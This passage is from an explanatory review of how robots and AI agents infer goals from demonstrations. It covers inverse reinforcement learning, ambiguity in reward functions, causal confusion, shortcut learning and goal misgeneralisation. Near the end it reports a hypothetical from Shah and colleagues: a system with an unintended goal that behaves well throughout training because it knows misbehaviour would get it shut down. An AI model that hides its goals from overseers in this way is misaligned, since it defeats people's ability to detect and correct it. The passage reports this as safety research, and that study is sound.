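The images turned 31 failures into successes and 48 successes into failures. If the images made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time, so the decline could be chance. The written description turned 18 failures into successes and 52 successes into failures. If the description made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 0.01% of the time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may have copied positions from the demonstration that were wrong for the new layout, but they didn't test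 this.

The experiment provides little evidence about how agents infer goals, because the model already had a written goal and a description of how the benchmark scores the task. A demonstration could only help it carry out the task. On the 15 tasks it never completed without a demonstration, the model succeeded in 2 of 150 runs with images. Many of its failures came from imprecise movements, which a recording of someone else's movements doesn't correct.

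Copying is a problem for trained models too. In *ICI-VLA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked with a vision-language model that writes its actions as numbers in text. Adding similar demonstrations to its input lowered its success rate on a standard set of simulated tasks from 94.5% to 71.5%. They then trained it with some of the action numbers hidden, so that it couldn't just continue a sequence and had to rely more on the current image. With the same kind of demonstrations, it then succeeded 97.7% of the time. The demonstrations only show how to do each step. A planner derives the steps and their order from the written instruction.

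In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) got a benefit from GPT-6 Astra without further training by changing when it sees the demonstration. Before acting, their agent writes its subgoals from 16 frames of the recording and a written outline of the demonstration's phases. During the task, it calls a specialised robot model for difficult grasps and can request a short clip of one moment in the demonstration, such as a grasp. In one run, the gripper closed on top of a coffee pot, so the agent watched the demonstrator's grasp and then picked the pot up by its handle.

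This raised success from 92.6% to 96.5% over the whole benchmark. The form of the demonstration mattered most on the longest tasks:

| What the agent receives | Changed instruction | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|
| Text notes from earlier attempts only | 85% | 72% |
| Notes and selected frames | 86% | 74% |
| Notes and the whole video | 84% | 66% |
| Notes, frames, outline and clips on request | 90% | 84% |

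Bao and colleagues ran their system 50 times in each test, so differences of a few points mean little. But the whole video clearly didn't produce the gain that the clips did. Of 100 sampled requests for clips, 68 came after something had gone wrong, so the agent was mostly using the recording to correct its technique rather than to find out what the task was.

People can also tell a language model in words how to interpret a demonstration. Bao and colleagues told the agent to find every object in its own camera images rather than take positions from the recording, a rule that SimpleICL had to learn from cross-group pairs. When the new task had a different goal from the recorded one, they also told the agent which parts of the demonstration no longer applied, so it didn't have to work that out itself.

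## What demonstrations cannot settle

Bao and colleagues had to tell their language model in words which parts of a demonstration no longer applied. Better video wouldn't always remove the need for such help, because no amount of watching can settle some questions about a person's goal. Since 2000, researchers have worked out mathematically which questions these are. They usually assume the observer knows how the environment works and exactly how likely the expert is to take each action in each situation, which is far more than one reference trajectory reveals.

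### Many rewards for one behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised every reward function that makes a given behaviour optimal. The expert's action must always lead, on average, to a next situation at least as valuable as any other action would. Oh derives this condition in the 2026 lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A reward of zero everywhere always meets it. The condition is linear, so if two reward functions fit the behaviour, their sum fits too. For example, a walk that is best for someone who values the tree and for someone who values the rock is also best for someone who values both.

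A less obvious change moves reward from one moment to another. It involves the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Choose any number Φ(s) for each situation s, then add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is called *potential shaping*. Whatever a move into a situation adds, the next move out of it takes away, so over a whole run everything cancels except −Φ for the starting situation, which no action can change.

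Suppose an expert can either go straight to a flag for a reward of 8, or fetch a coin first and earn 0 at the coin and 10 at the flag. Let Φ be −100 at the coin and 0 everywhere else.

| | Original reward | After shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Start to coin | 0 | −90 |
| Coin to flag | 10 | 110 |
| Total for the coin route, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 |
| Total for the coin route, γ = 0.89 | 8.9 | 7.9 |
| Total for the direct route | 8 | 8 |

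With a discount factor of 0.9, the expert fetches the coin under either reward function, even though the shaped one appears to punish reaching the coin severely. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that potential shaping never changes which behaviour is optimal. Without more knowledge of the environment, the only other kind of change guaranteed to preserve optimal behaviour is multiplying every reward by a positive number.

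In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward function cannot be detected from different kinds of evidence. One such change, *redistribution*, keeps the average reward of each action the same. If pushing a box sends it left half the time and right half the time, a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right has the same average as a reward of 1 for each.

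An expert who makes occasional mistakes, following the rule with β from inverse planning, reveals the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. A perfect expert reveals less, because someone who always takes the better of two actions never shows whether the other was slightly worse or disastrous. Occasional mistakes do show this, since the expert takes the worse action more often when it is only slightly worse. Recordings of a perfect expert also reveal almost nothing about rewards in places the expert never visits, except that going there can't have been worthwhile.

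*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves similar limits for much more general sets of situations and actions, including continuous ones such as the joint angles of a robot arm. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that if two reward functions produce identical data, no algorithm can tell them apart using only those data. Researchers can still agree on a rule for picking one, such as the margin or maximum entropy rule. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to pick one.

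### Harmless at home, risky elsewhere

Much of this ambiguity does no harm if the agent acts in the environment where it watched the expert. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the expert follows the rule with β, every reward function that fits the expert's behaviour ranks all policies in the same order in that environment. With a perfect expert, the reward functions that fit agree on the best policies but may rank the others differently. This can matter because training often stops short of the best policy.

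The guarantee disappears in a new environment. The coin example already shows this for the discount factor, since a change from 0.9 to 0.89 makes the two reward functions recommend different routes. Skalse and Abate illustrate the same problem with a slippery floor. When an agent on this floor tries to go right, it moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. The other directions work the same way. These numbers fit their example:

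| Result of a move | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both reward functions, and trying to go left earns −1, so an expert would behave the same way under either. On a dry floor, where the agent never slips, the first function rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

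Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible no matter how small the difference between the two environments is. But these are worst cases. The second reward function is odd, and an observer who considers simple goals more likely would prefer the first. The result for slippery floors also requires a reward that can depend on where a move happens to end up, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

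Inferring a goal is also difficult when the reference trajectory comes from another map. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the situations an agent can reach differ greatly between two environments, the reward learned for the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in preferences. In inverse planning those preferences are the prior over goals, and in one-shot imitation they come largely from the training pairs. When an agent does well on a new map, much of its success therefore comes from assumptions it had before it saw the reference.

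### Bad planning or a different goal

All these results assume that the observer knows how the expert turns a goal into behaviour. But people forget things, plan only a little way ahead and give in to temptation. An observer who doesn't know how someone errs has to work out the errors and the goal together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can separate the two, even with a preference for simple explanations.

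They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the result, p(R). Suppose an expert builds a house. All of these explanations fit:

| What the expert wants | How the expert plans |
|---|---|
| A house | Sensibly, with some mistakes |
| Nothing at all | Takes these actions whatever the reward |
| To take exactly these actions | Always picks the highest immediate reward |
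| To avoid exactly these actions | Always picks the lowest immediate reward |
| No house | As a sensible expert would for the opposite goal |

Watching the expert in more places doesn't help the agent choose between explanations of the expert's behaviour, because each explanation can be extended to cover whatever the expert does there. A wrong choice can lead to a large loss. Whatever the agent does, under some reward function consistent with the expert's behaviour it loses at least half as much as the worst possible agent could lose.

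Scientists usually deal with such cases by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. If a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, applying the planner to the reward produces that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But "the expert wants nothing and just takes these actions" needs only that program and a few extra lines, so it is close to the shortest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds only a little code, so "the expert wants no house" is about as simple as "the expert wants a house".

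They then argue that the explanation people would accept is longer, because it has to specify what counts as a mistake. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would include many such details. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds about it.

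This last step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture. The sensible explanation could be very complicated and still be the shortest, because human behaviour is complicated too. If a brain contains something like goals and a flawed planner, the shortest program for its behaviour may describe them. The explanation that the expert just takes these actions would then be slightly longer, because it adds lines to that program.

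The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists every event, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison isn't perfect, because someone who only wants predictions can ignore the difference between two explanations that predict the same events, but an agent that acts on someone's goal can't.

The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, even with a preference for short programs. A planner that minimises a number is as short as one that maximises it, so there is no neutral way to say which explanation has the two extra minus signs.

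Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about people that observation can't supply. They note that people often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes, so people must already share some of these assumptions. For a robot in a kitchen, it is easy to accept that the demonstrator is trying to succeed and usually does. This assumption rules out planners that ignore or oppose the goal, but not an expert whose goal is to make exactly the demonstrated movements. Excluding that possibility takes a further assumption, such as the lower prior that Baker and colleagues give to complicated goals.

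In an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, Paul Christiano describes the difficulty without relying on program length. He supposes that we have a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. He calls the task of using these to work out roughly what the person wants the "easy goal inference problem", and considers even this version wide open.

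Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, an agent has to identify which parts of the behaviour to drop, and predicting the behaviour accurately doesn't show which ones. Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one point to another, but probably not for designing a city. Most robot demonstrations are more like driving. Even so, an agent that chops the tree first to save six steps, when the expert broke the rock first, is assuming that the expert's order was not part of the goal.

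### Slightly wrong models of the demonstrator

Skalse and Abate worked out how wrong the standard models of human error can be before the observer infers a misleading reward function. The rule with β still works when the observer assumes the wrong value of β. If the true value is 2 and the observer assumes 1, the inferred rewards are twice as large as the real ones, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

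This is consistent with the earlier detour example, where β changed the odds enormously. The observer in that example had seen one run and assumed a fixed penalty per step, whereas here the observer knows the exact probability of every action and can rescale the rewards.

If the observer needs the whole ranking of policies, the rule tolerates no other error. If only the best policies matter, it is enough that the expert's most likely actions are always the best ones. A model that assumes a perfect expert tolerates no errors at all. None of the standard models guarantees a good result if the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or what the actions do.

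Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny deviations from the assumed behaviour can lead to an entirely wrong reward function. The simplest case is an expert who barely cares about the outcome. Someone with a slight preference for a house acts almost exactly like someone with a slight preference against one, so a small error in the model of behaviour can reverse the inferred goal. The paper's measure of error counts this as the largest possible mistake, although the expert would lose little from it.

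Experiments also suggest that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. Skalse and Abate describe this finding from a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, which used many models from psychology. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues showed that the results can be catastrophic when the observer is wrong about which options the person had. An observer would make this kind of mistake by failing to notice that the adult with the lamp had her hands full. Researchers have also tried to learn the model of human error from data, but Rohin Shah and colleagues ran into serious practical difficulties with this in 2019.

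With a more realistic model of how people plan, a program can infer a person's goal even from a failed attempt. The program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, does this by treating the person as someone with limited foresight who plans, acts and then plans again. A wrong turn may then reflect limited planning instead of a different goal.

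### Watching in several environments

Two reward functions can produce the same behavior in one environment and different behavior in another, so an observer can learn more by watching the expert in both. In the coin example, an expert with a discount factor of 0.89 would take the coin route under the original reward function and the direct route under the shaped one. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that an observer can recover a reward function up to a constant by watching a particular kind of noisy expert act on it under two discount factors or in sufficiently different environments.

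People can't change their discount factor on request, so the practical option is to change the environment. The observer may not need to recover the reward function completely. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2022 proof that the learned reward will transfer to new environments if the rules of the observed environments differ in the right way.

More recordings in the same kitchen can't replace recordings in different environments, because they only make the observer surer of behaviour that several goals already explain. Using different environments assumes that the person has the same goal in all of them and that the observer knows the rules of each. It also doesn't separate goals from bad planning, since a person can plan badly everywhere.

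### Asking the person

An agent can also show a person two runs and ask which is better. Skalse and colleagues worked out how much the answers reveal. In the coin example, questions about parts of a run can distinguish the two reward functions. Someone with the original reward function would be indifferent between walking to the coin and not moving, while someone with the shaped one would much rather not move. Questions about complete runs can't distinguish them, since the coin route is worth 9 and the direct route 8 under both.

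A person who sometimes answers wrongly can reveal more about their preferences than one who never does. Suppose mistakes become rarer as the difference in reward grows, by the same rule as in inverse planning. At β = 1, someone who chooses run A over run B 73% of the time gives A a reward 1 higher than B's, and someone who chooses A 88% of the time gives it a reward 2 higher. A person who never erred would choose A every time in both cases, so their answers would show that they prefer A but not by how much. The size of the difference matters when outcomes are uncertain. For example, knowing that someone prefers a house to bread, and bread to nothing, doesn't show whether they would give up certain bread for a 50% chance of a house.

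Enough noisy answers about parts of runs determine all the rewards except those for events that are impossible in that environment. But this requires asking the same questions many times and depends on the exact pattern of mistakes. It also assumes that people's answers reflect what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people describe their own values. Answers are behaviour too, so an observer needs a model of how people produce them.

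### Demonstrators who know they are teaching

A demonstrator can also remove ambiguity by choosing what to show. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats a person and a robot as partners in a game. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function at the start. The person therefore has a reason to choose informative actions, even if they aren't the most efficient.

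Suppose two routes to a flag are equally short, and one passes over a coin. Someone who only wants the flag picks either route with equal probability, while someone who wants both always takes the one with the coin. If the two goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees the person take the coin route should give "coin and flag" a probability of two thirds. A teacher who only wants the flag would avoid the coin, so if the observer knows the person is teaching, the coin route shows that the coin is part of the goal.

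In 2016 Mark Ho and colleagues found that people asked to teach a task by demonstration acted differently from people simply doing it. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning programs, which don't account for teaching, learned more from the teachers' demonstrations. The lamp experiment by Király and colleagues suggests that infants treat a lesson differently from other behaviour.

Teaching can resolve an ambiguity only if the demonstrator anticipates it, and the learner has to recognise whether a demonstration is a lesson. In the example with two equal routes, if the person takes the coin route and the robot treats an ordinary recording of this as a lesson, it will be certain that the coin matters, even though people who only want the flag take that route half the time.

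## When the agent learns the wrong goal

A robot that treats every recording as a lesson will make mistakes when the demonstrator isn't teaching. An agent trained by Google DeepMind had a worse form of this fault. It learned to follow a partner that always took the right route, and it kept following when researchers replaced that partner with one that always took the wrong route, even though it lost points for each mistake.

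### Following a partner into penalties

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) set out to build an agent that could learn a task by watching someone do it and then carry on alone. Their simulated world has obstacles and several coloured spheres. The agent has to visit the spheres in a secret circular order, which changes every episode and can be followed in either direction. It gains a point for the first sphere and for each correct one after it, and loses a point for each wrong one. With five spheres, a randomly chosen circuit has a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

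During training, a scripted partner that knew the order also visited the spheres. It vanished and reappeared at random, so the agent had to remember the route. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent only for its own visits, never for following the partner. An extra loss trained it to predict the partner's position. Agents that lacked the partner, a memory or this extra loss scored zero, and those with no partner learned to avoid the spheres.

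The fully trained agent relied heavily on what it was shown. Bhoopchand and colleagues had the partner go around the circle clockwise in some episodes and counterclockwise in others. Every correct circuit the agent completed in 1,000 trials went in the same direction as the partner's.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah, Varma and colleagues paired the same agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. Across 100 random seeds, with five spheres in worlds 32 metres square, the agent kept following the anti-expert and scored far worse than a program that moved at random. The agent's observations include its recent reward, so it had evidence that something was wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent repeats a wrong route even after its partner has left.

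The reward rules show why training didn't prevent this. Here are the scores for ten sphere visits:

| What the agent does | Partner knows the order | Partner is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the partner throughout | 10 | −8 |
| Follows until the first penalty, then finds the right order at once | 10 | 8 |
| Enters no spheres | 0 | 0 |

Training covered only the middle column, where the first two rows are identical. The training partners were nearly perfect, so the agent almost never received a penalty while following one and had no practice leaving in response.

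The training schedule probably strengthened the agent's dependence on its partner. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the partner's presence improved the agent's score, on a scale where an independent agent gets about 0, a pure follower 0.75, and one that follows and remembers perfectly 1. Their program adjusted the difficulty of the worlds to keep this measure between 0.75 and 0.85. In a simpler experiment with four spheres, an empty world and no such adjustment, the agent eventually stopped relying on its partner. It tried different orders of visiting the spheres, used the rewards to find the right one, and then completed the circuit more efficiently than the partner.

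### Competence in the wrong direction

Shah and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent competently pursues an unintended goal that had matched the intended one in training. The cleaning robot that empties the bin to collect the litter again is a different case, because its reward function was wrong. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from a plain loss of ability. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. Getting stuck loses an agent few points compared with skilfully following a bad partner, which loses points at every sphere.

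Their definition doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally. Its behaviour has to fit an unintended goal and not the intended one, and the agent has to be capable of pursuing the intended goal, perhaps after a little tuning. The sphere agent meets this last condition less clearly than it first seems. In Bhoopchand and colleagues' tests it couldn't solve the task without a partner, so it may not have been able to search for the right order. But it could at least have stopped entering spheres, which would have scored better.

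A model can infer the wrong goal without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks for each unknown value and then answers. Every example had two unknowns. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering. The examples fit both the goal of asking for missing values and the goal of asking something before answering, although the written instructions favoured the first.

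More varied training can remove the ambiguity, but it is difficult to know in advance which feature to vary. In the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the far right learned to run to the end of the level, and usually ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level was enough for agents to learn to collect it anywhere. Bhoopchand and colleagues similarly propose training their agent with unreliable partners and with partners that have other objectives.

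### More information, worse driving

The sphere agent failed to use information it had, but imitators can also fail because they have too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, and the other sees only the road. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. It predicts braking so well in the recordings that the first network learns to brake when the light is on. When this network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The second network can't see the light, so it has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and it drives well.

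This is *causal confusion*, in which the network treats a consequence of the expert's action as its cause. Tests on recorded data don't reveal it. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which a network that received the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. When driving, however, the network with past positions covered about half the distance between failures or stops and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the other network, though the collision counts varied a lot.

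To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one policy that can work with any subset of its inputs. They then run it with different subsets and use the rewards to estimate how much each input helps or hurts. They tested the method on three Atari games, with the previous action printed on the screen as a number to serve as a misleading cue. The method improved play in all three, and in two it matched a similar policy that had never seen the number. The method needs rewards or an expert to consult, and consulting the expert didn't work on the Atari games. It also depends on first separating the image into independent features.

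*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the starting state to work out which inputs to hide, without using rewards or expert queries. It tests this method on two simple control problems.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this diagnosis, arguing that the problem is a form of the drift that affects behavioural cloning in general. The remedy would then be to measure and correct that drift, without searching for causes. Under both accounts, the dashboard network would do well on recordings and fail on the road, so the example doesn't show which is right.

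### Copying the last action

An agent is especially likely to rely on the previous action, because consecutive actions are usually the same. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 60 frames and then driving for 40. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. But when the policy drives the car itself, it repeats its own previous action, so after stopping at a red light it stays stopped when the light turns green.

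*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested for this habit in six simulated robots. The policies needed joint positions from two successive frames to infer speed, but those frames also revealed the last action. For every robot, past actions predicted the policy's next action better than they predicted the expert's.

Their cure adds a second network that tries to recover the expert's previous action from the policy's internal features, while training pushes the policy to prevent this. The second network also receives the correct next action. The policy therefore has no reason to discard information that the two actions share, which it needs. A further penalty limits how much information passes through the policy at all. These are the average rewards on three of the robots:

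| Robot | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the cure | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Wen and colleagues' fix more than doubled the agent's reward on Walker2d, but the agent still earned little more than half the expert's reward. With DAgger, an older method in which the expert says what to do in situations the agent reaches, the agent earned 2,170 on the same task with 1,000 queries. Wen and colleagues also report that their improvement was not yet significant with image inputs.

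Some newer policies have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Successive actions were linked roughly 10 to 100 times more weakly in these policies than in the demonstrations. Torne and colleagues therefore train the policy to reproduce its past actions as well as predict future ones, almost the reverse of what Wen and colleagues do. Across six simulated tasks, this improved performance by more than 30% on average over policies without a history.

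*BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that such training helps only on some tasks. In one simulated task, a robot had to enter a seven-digit code, and its network was trained to count the buttons pressed, which is what it needed to know. The training made the count more accurate on expert recordings, but on the robot's own runs the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

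Mark and colleagues say this happens because expert recordings cover very few of the histories a robot can produce. For example, if a robot misses a button and tries again, its history won't match any recording. Their system uses a vision-language model to pick out a few key moments, such as each button press, and gives the policy only those. On real robots, its success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's. However, someone has to define the key moments for each task.

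The original plan vectors largely avoid this problem because the first and current images of a run don't show what the agent just did.

The way engineers define the training target can also create a shortcut. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a small network to correct a large robot model while a person occasionally takes over. The target is the person's action minus the large model's, so if the model would move 5 cm and the person moves 3 cm, the target is −2 cm. If the small network receives the large model's action as input, it can learn to cancel that action, and then it has to learn the person's whole action from a handful of corrections.

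Guo and colleagues prove that this problem has the same solutions as cloning the person from scratch, so more data can't remove the shortcut. The proof doesn't show that the small network must do badly, because its performance also depends on its size and the number of corrections. Hiding the model's action from the small network works well. In a real socket-insertion task, success rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. Guo and colleagues call causal confusion "a standing hazard of imitation learning" because nobody has shown that a cure for one instance transfers to another.

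### Reproducing an accident

An agent can also copy a mistake because it can't tell from its instructions that it is one. If the expert in Craft World accidentally eats bread on its way to a tree, the reference vector in Devin and colleagues' system represents "chop a tree, eat bread" and doesn't mark eating the bread as unintended.

The expert ate the bread by accident and made no detour, since the bread lay on its route. On the agent's map, the bread may be in a far corner. Once the agent has cut down the tree, the difference between the two vectors is "eat bread", so the agent crosses the map to eat it.

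Training on pairs doesn't necessarily help. Suppose experts eat bread on purpose in 30% of tasks and by accident in 5% of the others. If bread disappears in a reference, there is about a 90% chance that the expert meant to eat it, so the best prediction is usually that the second expert will eat bread too. The first and last frames don't show a detour that could reveal whether the expert meant to eat the bread, or a signal like the "Oops" that led three-year-olds to leave out a useless step.

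The scoring rule reinforces the error, because an agent that correctly ignored the accident would fail.

### Shortcuts in large robot models

Models trained on far more data still learn wrong rules of this kind. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) told three simulated robots to put a spoon on a towel, but all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead. The training data included both tasks, but in separate collections with different surroundings, and the robots' behaviour depended more on the scene than on the instruction.

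The effect also occurred on a real robot. A widely used model was trained on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and demonstrations of another filmed from viewpoint B. When the robot received the second instruction at viewpoint A, it carried out the first.

Xing and colleagues trace this to how researchers assemble robot datasets. Suppose two laboratories each contribute half the data, with no camera positions or tasks in common. The camera position then reveals which laboratory made the recording, and so which tasks are possible. Their measure of this link is

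4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within the two collections, in bits. If each laboratory has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to a third. That fall is partly an effect of the scaling, because the camera still identifies the laboratory every time. Overlap between the collections is what breaks the link, for example when both laboratories film the same tasks from the same positions.

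*APT* (2026) shows that if the scene leaves at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, a policy that ignores the instruction has a training loss at most ε higher than one that uses it. Suppose each scene has two possible instructions, one of them correct 99% of the time. Ignoring the instruction then raises the loss by at most 0.056, compared with up to 0.69 if the two were equally common. Likewise, if each training scene allows only one task, a network can ignore a reference video with almost no increase in training loss.

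One fix is to remove the misleading input, though *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) points out that other tasks may need it. More data helps only if it adds the right variation. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the network towards what matters using recordings of where people look, which requires eye tracking.

### Which fault is it?

A run can fail for three different reasons, and each needs a different fix. The demonstration may be ambiguous, as in the cluttered scenes that *ICLR* deals with. The agent may infer the wrong goal even though the demonstration gave enough evidence for the right one. Or it may infer the right goal but carry out the task badly.

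| Fault | Example | Test | Result that points to this fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstration | The expert breaks a rock that may only have been in the way | Add a demonstration in which the rock blocks nothing | The agent's choice becomes correct |
| Wrong inference | The agent follows a partner that keeps causing penalties | Make the intended goal and the suspected one require different actions | The agent competently does what the suspected goal requires |
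| Bad execution | The robot reaches for the right cup and drops it | Score the choice of object separately from the result | The choice is right and the result is wrong |

The first test can mislead if the agent makes poor use of demonstrations in general. It helps to check whether people who see only the original recording also disagree about its goal. The second test shows that the agent is at fault only if the evidence available to it settles the question. In Li and colleagues' tests, for example, the robot that reached for an object's old position was at fault because it could see where the object had moved.

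*From Intention to Execution* (2025) applies the third test to vision-language-action models. Most of those built on pretrained vision-language models had the right intention 80% to 100% of the time, even in unfamiliar conditions, but completed the task far less often. Poor execution therefore explains many of their failures. The coke-can result is consistent with this, because Xing and colleagues found their failures in scenes that suggested a different task.

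A single run can also have more than one fault. *Act with Intent* (2026) trains a robot on explicit descriptions of intent, and acknowledges that the method cannot revise an intent when the results contradict it. If the intent is wrong, better execution would only make the robot carry it out more reliably.

### What alignment researchers conclude

Many AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, see goal misgeneralisation as a reason for concern about much more capable systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists it as one of two general ways in which training by reward could produce misaligned agents, and stresses that a perfect reward function doesn't prevent it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says that ordinary progress may make the problem worse, because a better model of the world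 helps an agent with the wrong goal plan towards it more competently.

Shah and colleagues imagine a system that has an unintended goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. It would act exactly like a well-behaved system throughout training, so no one could tell the two apart by their scores. They call one of their catastrophe stories "quite implausible" as written, but know of no technical reason that rules out such an outcome.

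The experiments give limited support to that extrapolation. They show that correct feedback can be consistent with more than one goal, but many of the examples were built to demonstrate the failure, and Shah and colleagues say that such examples reveal little about how common the failure is. Their account also doesn't predict which goal a network will learn.

It is also unclear how many of these failures involve anything like a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition covers even an image classifier that identifies wolves by the snow behind them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* suggests that a robot model may be blending memorised movements that particular scenes trigger. Such a robot would pick up the wrong object but might not find a way around obstacles to reach it. The sphere agent is stronger evidence of a goal, because it followed its partner across terrain it had never seen.

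Shah and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep every goal that fits its training and ask a person when those goals call for different actions. This suits an agent with an ambiguous reference trajectory, but the agent might ask constantly if it acts only when every goal calls for the same action.

Another proposal is to train agents to minimise their worst expected regret instead of maximising average reward. *Regret* is the gap between the best possible score in a level and the agent's own. Suppose the coin is away from the end of the level in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 0.1% of the available reward on average, so ordinary training may never correct it, but its regret in that one level is very large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that minimising the worst expected regret rules out such an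 error, which can persist even when average reward is near-optimal. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. They also need a reward function to calculate regret, which an agent with only a reference trajectory doesn't have.
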